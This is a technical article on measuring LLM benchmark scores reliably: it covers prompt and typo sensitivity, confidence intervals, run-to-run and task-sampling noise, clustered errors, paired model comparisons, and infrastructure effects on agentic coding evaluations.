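Models can also be consistently wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite results from ToRR, a table-reading benchmark that measures consistency by how little the score on each question varies. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy, 4%, and the highest consistency, 63%. Models with 28% to 34% accuracy had 47% consistency, and the most accurate model had 47% accuracy and 59% consistency. Consistency was lowest at intermediate accuracies, as the threshold explanation predicts, but run-to-run noise would produce the same pattern.

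Fleiss' kappa is a better way to compare agreement between benchmarks because it adjusts for the score. When answers are marked right or wrong, kappa is essentially the share of the variance that lies between questions rather than within them. In the human marking by Hua and colleagues, all 12 templates gave the same result on 86% of ARC-Challenge questions but only 68% of MATH questions. Kappa was 0.77 for ARC-Challenge and 0.79 for MATH, so most of the apparent difference in consistency disappears after adjusting for the score. Kappa for GPQA Diamond was 0.67, so its results still depended somewhat more on the template.

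### Two patterns of loss

Threshold effects and brittleness should affect different tasks. If a new prompt acts like a small drop in ability, it lowers the log-odds of success on every task by the same amount. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) uses a general version of item response theory that gives each prompt and each question its own parameters. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, changing the prompt shifts the log-odds of success on every question by the same amount.

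If the model is brittle regardless of task difficulty, the new prompt might instead cause a fixed share d of otherwise successful attempts to fail, so a success rate of p falls to p(1 − d). The table compares a drop of 0.5 in log-odds with a prompt that makes one in ten otherwise successful attempts fail (d = 0.1).

| Success rate before | Points lost, equal drop in log-odds | Points lost, one success in ten ruined |
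|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 5 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 10 |

The tasks that the model nearly always solves are therefore the best place to look. Suppose the success rates in the running example follow the Beta model, so that about 41 of the 200 tasks have rates above 90%, and that the model solves 12 fewer tasks per run on average with a new prompt. The 41 easy tasks will account for only about one of those 12 if this is a threshold effect, but about five if the new prompt makes attempts fail at random. Ten runs of each prompt should be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

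A parser that fails at random produces the same pattern as a brittle model. The difference shows up only when someone reads the replies.

### Published drops converted to log-odds

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. If a prompt change lowered every model's log-odds equally, some would still lose more points than others because their starting scores differ. The next table uses the typo results from Romanou and colleagues, averaged over their six multiple-choice benchmarks.

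| Model | Original score | With typos | Points lost | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 | 0.39 |

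The three Qwen3 models lost about the same amount in log-odds, although the smaller ones lost more points. Log-odds losses differed more between model families. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B started with the same score, but Qwen3-8B lost twice as many points, so some of the sensitivity comes from the model rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

These scores are too close together for a strong test. The same shift of 0.4 would lower Llama-3.1-8B's score by 9.5 points and Qwen3-32B's by 6.8, a difference of less than 3 points. The conversion is also rough because it treats each average as if every task had the same success rate.

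Claude Opus 4.5 lost slightly fewer points to word-level changes when it wrote out its reasoning. Romanou and colleagues report that its score fell from 93.0% to 90.6% with reasoning and from 92.0% to 89.2% without. In log-odds, these losses are 0.32 and 0.33, so nearly all of the apparent protection comes from starting closer to 100%.

**Typos in reasoning tests.** In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put typos in a tenth of the words in questions from four benchmarks. When they replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, Mistral-7B fell from 58.8% to 47.6%, a loss of 0.45 in log-odds. GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, a loss of 0.81. Guessing explains most of the difference between these losses, so it is weak evidence against equal shifts. Two of the benchmarks offer two possible answers and one offers four, so random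 guessing would score about 31% on average, which limits how far a weak model can fall. After a correction for guessing, the losses are 0.76 and 0.87.

GPT-5.4's result with reasoning turned on is harder to explain. The model started at 90.5%, almost the same score as without reasoning, but lost 14.7 points instead of 9.3. A threshold effect cannot easily account for a larger drop from nearly the same starting score. The sample for this model was much smaller than the 1,000 questions per benchmark used for the open models, so chance may have contributed.

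Some of these typos also changed the problem. If a typo turns 48 into 84, the reference answer is wrong for the new question. Zhu and colleagues looked at GSM8K problems that models had solved before a letter-swapping typo was added. With the typo, the models failed 77% of the problems where it was in a number and 33% of the rest. Like the faulty synonyms in MMLU, such errors tend to lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores.

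Spiess and colleagues report the widest range of scores. They took short Python programs from CRUXEval and rewrote them without changing what the programs do, for example by turning "for" loops into "while" loops or inserting code that never runs. They then ran the new versions to check that the outputs matched. The model replies in free text, so guessing has little effect.

| Model | Original programs | Rewritten programs | Points lost | Log-odds lost |
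|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B Instruct | 48.9% | 45.7% | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 10.8 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 9.3 | 1.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 22.8 | 3.70 |

The assumption that every model's score shifts by the same log-odds fits these results badly. If GPT-5.2 had lost the same log-odds as Nemotron 14B, its score would have fallen by less than half a point. The model with an original score near 50% was among the least affected, and the largest drop came from a model with an almost perfect original score.

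The result for GPT-5.2 should be interpreted cautiously, because every other change had a similar effect. Its score fell to 75.8% when the researchers renamed the variables and to 79.6% when they kept the programs but changed the inputs. With the longer prompt about errors, it fell to 76.2% even on the original programs and inputs. Its true success rate on such programs may be between 75% and 80%, with only the exact published version producing 99%. Either memorization of the public benchmark or an unnoticed difference in the first run would explain the 99%.

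Gemini 3 Pro had the same original score and stayed above 95% after all of these changes to the programs and inputs. A near-perfect score can be robust, but is not always. Together, these results do not support a general rule that prompt changes move middling scores most. Being near the threshold explains some differences, such as those within the Qwen3 family. Others depend on the model, the kind of change and whether the variant preserves the task.

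### Finding what disrupts a brittle model

If a model starts failing tasks that it used to solve every time, the next step is to change one feature of the prompt at a time. Zhu and colleagues did this for typos. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with clean text and 56.9% with swapped letters. It scored 84.0% when they added filler such as "um", so extra length was not the main problem.

They trace the damage to how misspelled words split into tokens. The resulting fragments are rare and draw a large share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next step. But fragmentation alone isn't enough to cause failure. Errors typical of scanned text split words into even more fragments but did little harm to Llama-3.3-70B, probably because those fragments were familiar.

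The location of the typos also mattered. In a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added, swapping letters in the sentences needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21 points. The same amount of swapping in the irrelevant sentences lowered it by 2.5 points, a loss small enough to be due to chance.

This kind of problem is harder to fix than to find. A spellchecker recovered some of the lost accuracy in two of four tests but lowered accuracy further in the other two, where it sometimes replaced a misspelled word with the wrong word. For a benchmark, it is simpler to use clean text for the main score and report the results with typos separately.

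### Checks to run, in order

1. Run both prompts several times. If repeats of one prompt move the score as far as the change of prompt does, there is nothing to explain yet.
2. For each prompt, count the replies that the grader could not parse and those that hit the length limit. Raise the limit and rerun if many replies are incomplete.
3. Regrade the saved replies for every task whose result changed, in either direction. A few dozen can be marked by hand, ideally by someone who does not know which prompt produced which reply. For larger sets, use one model judge with fixed instructions and check a sample of its verdicts.
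4. Read both versions of those tasks. Confirm that the variant keeps every number, option and condition, and that each prompt asks for what the grader rewards. Remove any variant that fails.
5. Group the tasks by their success rates in separate runs of the original prompt, then measure the loss in each group. Losses concentrated in the middle point to a threshold effect. Similar proportional losses in every group, including the easiest, point to brittleness.
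6. If the easiest tasks suffered too, undo the differences between the two prompts one at a time until the score recovers.

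## Work out the uncertainty of one score

A change in a score means little unless it is larger than luck would produce, so every score needs a margin of error. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. When a model attempts N unrelated tasks once each and scores p,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

One attempt has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging N independent attempts divides it by N. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is on the same scale as the score. In the running example, it is √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points.

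If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 43% to 57%, about 7 points either side of the score. If many testers each collected 200 tasks of the same kind and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true success rate on such tasks.

| Tasks | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval at 50% | Standard error at 90% |
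|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 32% to 68% | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% | 3.0 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 43% to 57% | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 46% to 54% | 1.3 points |

Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks. An interval of 1 point either side of a 50% score would require about 9,600 tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of tasks next to every score. But only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, according to a finding cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

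### When the normal approximation fails

If a model solves every task or none, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero, even for a test of three tasks. Near those extremes, the interval can also extend below 0% or above 100%. For example, a model that solves 9 of 10 tasks gets an interval from 71% to 109%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the results, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 tasks, and built a statistics package that reports nothing for fewer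 than 15.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96. It moves the centre of the interval towards 50% and never goes outside the range from 0% to 100%. For 9 successes in 10, it runs from 60% to 98%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. For a model that solves 20 tasks out of 20, both intervals start at 84%.

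The choice makes no difference in the running example, since the Wilson interval is also 43% to 57%. It matters much more for the success rate on a single task, which is usually based on only a few attempts. If a model solves a task ten times out of ten, the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%, so the model might still fail that task a quarter of the time.

### Separate task-sampling noise from run-to-run noise

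The 7-point margin combines two kinds of luck. The benchmark may happen to contain easier or harder tasks than others like it (task-sampling noise), and the model may have had a good or bad run (run-to-run noise). Write V_task for the variance of success rates between tasks and V_run for the average variance of an attempt within a task. If the model runs the whole benchmark K times, the variance of its average score is

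Var = (V_task + V_run/K) / N

More runs shrink only the second term. If both variances are 0.125, as they are under Wang's Beta model, the standard error is 3.5 points with one run and 2.6 with ten, and it can't fall below 2.5 however many runs are added.

How much extra runs help depends on the success rates of the individual tasks. The next table compares four benchmarks, each with 200 tasks and an average success rate of 50%.

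| Success rates behind a 50% score | V_task | V_run | Standard error, one run | Standard error, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.083 | 0.167 | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Beta model | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Half at 0%, half at 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

The standard error for one run doesn't depend on how the variance is split between V_task and V_run, because the two always add up to p(1 − p). Repeating the run reduces the variance, and most of the reduction comes from the first few repeats. Miller works through the case where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case, two runs cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

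Adding new tasks reduces the uncertainty more than repeating the same ones. Under the Beta model, 2,000 attempts on 2,000 different tasks would give a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 2.6 for ten runs of 200 tasks. But hard tasks are expensive to write, so repeats are often the only option.

To calculate the standard error from repeated runs, the tester averages the results for each task, takes the standard deviation of those 200 averages and divides it by √200. A common mistake is to treat 2,000 attempts at 200 tasks as attempts at 2,000 different tasks, which in this example would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of 2.6.

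For multiple-choice tests where the model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the right letter. This eliminates run-to-run noise, so the tester doesn't need to repeat the questions.

### When only these exact tasks matter

Sometimes the tester only wants to know how well the model does on the tasks in the benchmark, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. Task-sampling noise is then irrelevant, and the variance is V_run/(K·N). In the running example, the standard error is 2.5 points after one run and 0.8 points after ten.

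Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where a learner only needs to pass on those questions. A list of important unsolved problems is similar, because solving them is the goal. But testers use most benchmarks to estimate a broader ability, so the uncertainty of a score has to include task-sampling noise.

The wrong formula can make an interval too wide as well as too narrow. In an analysis of 22 models, NIST found that the ordinary formula overstated the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but was valid for generalized accuracy, which is the success rate on similar questions. NIST also describes a regression method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

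### Run-to-run noise on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, then ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the highest score was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the lowest. The table shows six of the twelve combinations.

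| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 61.8%, 65.0% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 points | 60.6%, 66.6% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 1.5 points | 31.6%, 37.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2% | 1.5 points | 17.0%, 21.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 21.4%, 26.4% |
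| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 points | 19.8%, 25.2% |

These fluctuations are about as large as the formula predicts. If run-to-run noise makes up half of the total variance, an agent that averages 34.4% on 500 tasks should have a standard deviation between runs of √(0.113/500), or 1.5 points, which matches DeepSWE-preview's 1.5 points.

The figures leave out task-sampling noise because the tasks stayed the same. A single run has a standard error of 2.1 points when used to estimate how DeepSWE-preview would do on similar tasks.

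At temperature zero, the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and four of the six were at least 1.5. The variation was never smaller than at the recommended temperature, and in some cases it was larger. Each standard deviation comes from only ten runs and is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Thinking Machines showed that a server's changing load affects rounding and can change which token ranks first, even at temperature zero. Willison (2025) points out that this happens on every type of chip and matters more than the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which is the popular explanation.

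One different token can change everything an agent does afterward. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent scaffold, its median position was token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at a temperature of 0. Agents write thousands of tokens per task, so the lower temperature delayed the first difference only slightly.

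In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change part of Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the model guessed which file it needed, searched only that file, and later inserted its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. An agent's tools can also add variation, for example when a command takes longer than usual.

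Making a model's answers perfectly repeatable would not make a single score more precise. Miller imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every success rate becomes 0% or 100%. V_run falls from 1/6 to zero, but V_task rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

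If the success rates instead start out spread between 33% and 100%, temperature zero also raises their average, from 67% to 75%.

### Correct for related tasks

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are unrelated, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or many bugs from one code repository. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. Suppose the 200 tasks in the running example came in 100 pairs, and the model always solved both tasks in a pair or neither. There would then be only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 5.0 points instead of 3.5.

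Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates this effect from the results:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

sᵢ and sⱼ are the results for two different tasks in the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts every such pair in both orders. A pair adds to the sum if its two results match and subtracts from it if they differ. In the example with 100 pairs, each of the 200 terms is 0.25, so the sum is 50. Dividing by 200² gives 0.00125, which equals the ordinary variance, so the total variance doubles and its square root is 5.0 points.

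Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It multiplied the standard error by 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in several languages, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

When every group contains m tasks, there is a shortcut, which is to multiply the standard error by

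√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the share of the variance in task scores that lies between groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic creates many versions of a school math problem from one template, and ρ was 0.74 because a small math model tended to do about equally well on every version. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

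The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from 12 repositories. For a typical agent, ρ was about 0.03. Choosing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

If the running example had 20 groups of ten tasks, its standard error would be 4.0 points with a ρ of 0.03 and 6.8 with a ρ of 0.3. ρ depends on the number of runs, because run-to-run noise is independent across tasks and makes scores within a group less similar. Qiu averaged 16 attempts per problem on GSM-Symbolic, so ρ would be lower for a single attempt.

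These corrections need many groups. Qiu also calculated intervals by resampling whole groups of results. The intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, since a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Estimating ρ from other agents' earlier results on the same tasks raised coverage to about 94%, and three earlier agents were nearly as useful as ten. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered normal intervals were too narrow on small tests. Their alternative is a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

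Rewordings of the same question also form a group. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks each question in six ways and resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases. Similarly, a tester who runs ten prompt variants on each of 200 tasks has 2,000 results but only 200 groups to resample.

### Add the prompt as a source of error

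Each of these margins describes the model with one particular prompt. If the tester wants to know how the model would do with any sensible prompt, the choice of template adds uncertainty too. Suppose the tester divides K runs equally among J templates, and write V_prompt for the variance of the expected score between templates. Then

Var = (V_task + V_run/K) / N + V_prompt / J

The last term does not contain N, so adding tasks never reduces it. If scores differ between templates with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single run with one template has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3²), or 4.6 points, and the margin grows from 7 points to 9. The table compares ways to reduce this margin.

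| Design | Attempts | From tasks | From runs | From prompts | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one template, one run | 200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 points |
| 200 tasks, one template, ten runs | 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 points |
| 2,000 tasks, one template, one run | 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 points |
| 200 tasks, ten templates, one run each | 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 points |

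Running ten templates once each takes as many attempts as running one template ten times and gives a much more precise result. It even improves precision more than a tenfold increase in the number of tasks. A tester limited to 200 attempts could use each of ten templates on 20 randomly chosen tasks, which lowers the standard error from 4.6 to about 3.7 points. However, 20 tasks are too few to give a useful score for any one template.

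A standard deviation of 3 points is plausible. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* (2026) reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points. With a standard deviation of 3, the best and worst templates would typically differ by 7 points in a set of five and 9 points in a set of ten.

The wording of the questions can have a similar effect. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight sets of questions and compared each model's score on the original wording with its average over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by as much as 15 points. It raised some models' scores and lowered others' on the same questions. Jo and Wilson recommend generating several rewordings of each question and resampling the results in groups, one per question. Writing more questions in the same style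 would not correct the problem, because their wordings would share the same quirks.

Prompt variance is irrelevant if people will only use the model with one fixed template, as in a finished product. The tester can then run the benchmark with that template and drop the last term.

### Messing's estimate of the missing error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same approach to evaluations in which a model judges the answers, where the choice of judge is another source of error. In applications to AI safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included every source of error, so the correct margins were two to three times as wide. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 40% to 60%, which Kaplan still quotes.

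These figures are for evaluations with AI judges, where averaging over several judges reduced the error more than any other single change. They don't apply directly to a benchmark with an answer key. In the running example, the ordinary standard error is 3.5 points, 24% smaller than the full standard error of 4.6 points.

The gap widens as a benchmark grows, because adding tasks shrinks the ordinary standard error but not the error due to the prompt. With 2,000 tasks, the ordinary standard error would be 1.1 points, 65% below the full standard error of 3.2. Using the ordinary one, the tester would report a margin of about 2 points, and the interval would contain the model's average over all templates only half the time.

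Messing saw this in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these contests using five prompts, and Messing compared single combinations of judge and prompt with the average over all of them. Ordinary 95% intervals from one combination contained that average reasonably often with 100 contests, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

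The problem was milder on MMLU, which has an answer key. Ordinary intervals contained the true accuracy 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets. Messing also used a small pilot study to decide how to divide the budget, which roughly halved the error at larger budgets for the same number of model calls.

The MMLU analysis also shows how a faulty prompt can inflate V_prompt. One of the five prompts did not ask for a letter, so many replies ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded that prompt. Counting the incomplete replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance to 70%.

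Published intervals often leave out even the task-sampling noise. The intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, include only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. OpenAI uses a similar method in its GPT-5 system card and acknowledges that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

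The choice of scaffold can also affect an agent's score. Messing analyzed results for 17 models with six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and estimated that the effect of a scaffold on a particular model varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Including this variation raises the standard error from 5.3 to 6.4 points for a model that solves half of the 89 tasks in a single run.

The difference between scaffolds can be far larger. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym at the same temperature. A margin wide enough to cover both scores would be almost useless, so it is better to report a separate score for each scaffold.

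## Judge whether a gain of a few points is real

Suppose model A, the model in the running example, solves 100 of the 200 tasks and model B solves 108. B's score of 54% is 4 points higher. The simplest test treats the two scores as unrelated measurements and divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (B − A) / √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the gap between them has a standard error of 5.0 points. The 4-point gap is therefore 0.8 standard errors (z = 0.8). If the models were equally good, luck would produce a gap of 4 points or more, in either direction, about 42% of the time. This probability is called the p-value. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 5%, which requires a z of at least 1.96.

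### Compare the models task by task

This test doesn't use the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. If the benchmark happened to contain easy tasks, both scores were higher. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by comparing the two models' results on each task.

| | A solved | A failed |
|---|---|---|
| B solved | 80 | 28 |
| B failed | 20 | 72 |

The models had the same result on 152 tasks, which give no information about which model is better. If they are equally good, each of the other 48 tasks is like a coin toss. B would win 24 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √48/2, or about 3.5. It won 28, so z is 4 divided by 3.5. In one step,

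z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses) = 8/√48 ≈ 1.15

This is the sign test. The exact coin-toss probabilities give a p-value of about 31%, so B's lead could still easily be luck.

How much pairing helps depends on how often the models disagree. The same 4-point gain can come from very different numbers of disagreements.

| Tasks only B solved | Tasks only A solved | z |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 46 | 0.8 |
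| 28 | 20 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.3 |

The top row is roughly what two unrelated models would produce, and pairing doesn't help there. In the bottom row, the models disagree on only 12 tasks, and the gain is significant. A reader with only the two averages can't tell these cases apart, which is a good reason for testers to publish the result for each task.

### Wang's rule of thumb

Wang made paired comparisons between models on many benchmarks, covering more than 100,000 pairs. For models with similar scores, the standard error of the difference was usually about the same as the standard error of one score:

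SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

In the running example, both are 3.5 points. The unpaired test gives √2 times as much.

The rule follows from the Beta model. If A and B have the same success rate on every task, the variance between tasks cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other, leaving only run-to-run noise. That noise makes up half of each model's variance, so the difference between the two scores has the same variance as a single score. By the same reasoning, running model A twice would give different results on about 50 of the 200 tasks, so the 48 disagreements between A and B are no more than a tester would expect from one unchanged model.

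A reader can use this rule to judge published scores without the task-level results. The next table shows how large a gain must be to reach significance when each model attempts every task once.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gain needed from 50% | Gain needed from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 30 | 18 points | 11 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 10 points | 6 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 7 points | 4 points |
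| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4 points | 3 points |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |

The values for the two smallest benchmarks are rough, because the normal approximation is unreliable with so few tasks. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when scores are close to chance. Wang found that the noise there is closer to the unpaired value, because when two models are guessing, the questions one gets right are mostly unrelated to the questions the other gets right.

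Requiring that two published confidence intervals not overlap is much stricter than testing the difference between the scores. Each score in the running example has a margin of 7 points, so the intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds 14 points. An unpaired test of the difference requires a gap of 10 points, and a paired test requires 7.

### Add repeated attempts

Most of the noise that remains after pairing comes from models answering the same question differently each time, and repeated attempts reduce it. Wang illustrates the combined effect of pairing and repeated attempts using HumanEval's 164 programming problems and models that score about 50%.

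| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt per task | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the smallest detectable difference to 8 points. Using both lowers it much further, because each removes a different kind of noise. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 used neither. Its 95% intervals extended about 7 points either side of each score, so by its own method a difference between two scores had to exceed about 10 points to be significant. Wang notes that many of the differences it listed did not.

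A comparison of two training runs shows the same improvement on real data. Wang took two runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and tested them on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as training continued. Run B scored higher throughout, but an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. Pairing by task gave a z of 1.7, just short of significance. When Wang also averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, z rose to 3.5, which would occur by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons.

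The steady lead on the training chart would not have been enough by itself, because every point comes from the same tasks and a model that happens to suit them will lead at every step. Wang could rely on the lead here because the standard error from differences between tasks was only about a sixth of that from run-to-run variation. On MATH500, that ratio was typically less than a half.

Taking a ratio of one half for the running example gives an idea of how many attempts a tester needs.

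| Attempts per task, each model | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gain | Chance of detecting a real 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 21% |
| 2 | 2.7 points | 5.3 points | 31% |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 4.1 points | 48% |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 3.6 points | 58% |
| 20 | 1.7 points | 3.4 points | 64% |

With one attempt per task, a tester would miss a real 4-point gain about four times out of five. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that B is no better than A. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −3 to +11 points, so B could be slightly worse than A or much better.

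### What a significant difference leaves open

With enough attempts, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions. On each attempt at a question, one model has a 60% chance of being right and the other has a 61% chance. Thousands of attempts would show that the second model is better, but both would score 100% if they answered each question many times and gave their most common answer.

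The model with the higher average can also be the wrong choice for a particular use. In another of Wang's examples, one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so they average 50% and 10%. If a program can check the answers, as it can with formal proofs, the second model will eventually solve every problem through repeated attempts, while the first will remain at 50%.

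A statistically significant difference also doesn't identify its own cause. Wang compared models whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. On NQ, a question-answering test, these pairs differed significantly more often than expected by chance. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they did so less often. A researcher who trains one model with a new method and one without can therefore find a real difference that the method did not cause. Training several models each way is the only direct check, though it is expensive.

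### Check that the setup matched

The statistics so far assume that both models took the same test. This is hard to guarantee with agents, because an agent installs software, runs programs and can run out of memory or time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how much computing resources affect scores.

The experiment began after Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed the agent that amount but also enforced it as a strict limit, shutting down the task's container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) as soon as usage exceeded it. A brief spike in memory use could therefore end an attempt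 that would have succeeded. The leaderboard's provider allowed temporary overuse.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, and kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount (1×) | 5.8% | none |
| Three times that amount (3×) | 2.1% | about +2 points (p = 0.40) |
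| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3×, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score barely changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above 3×, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes cannot account for the whole gain. The agent could now use approaches that were impossible with fewer resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

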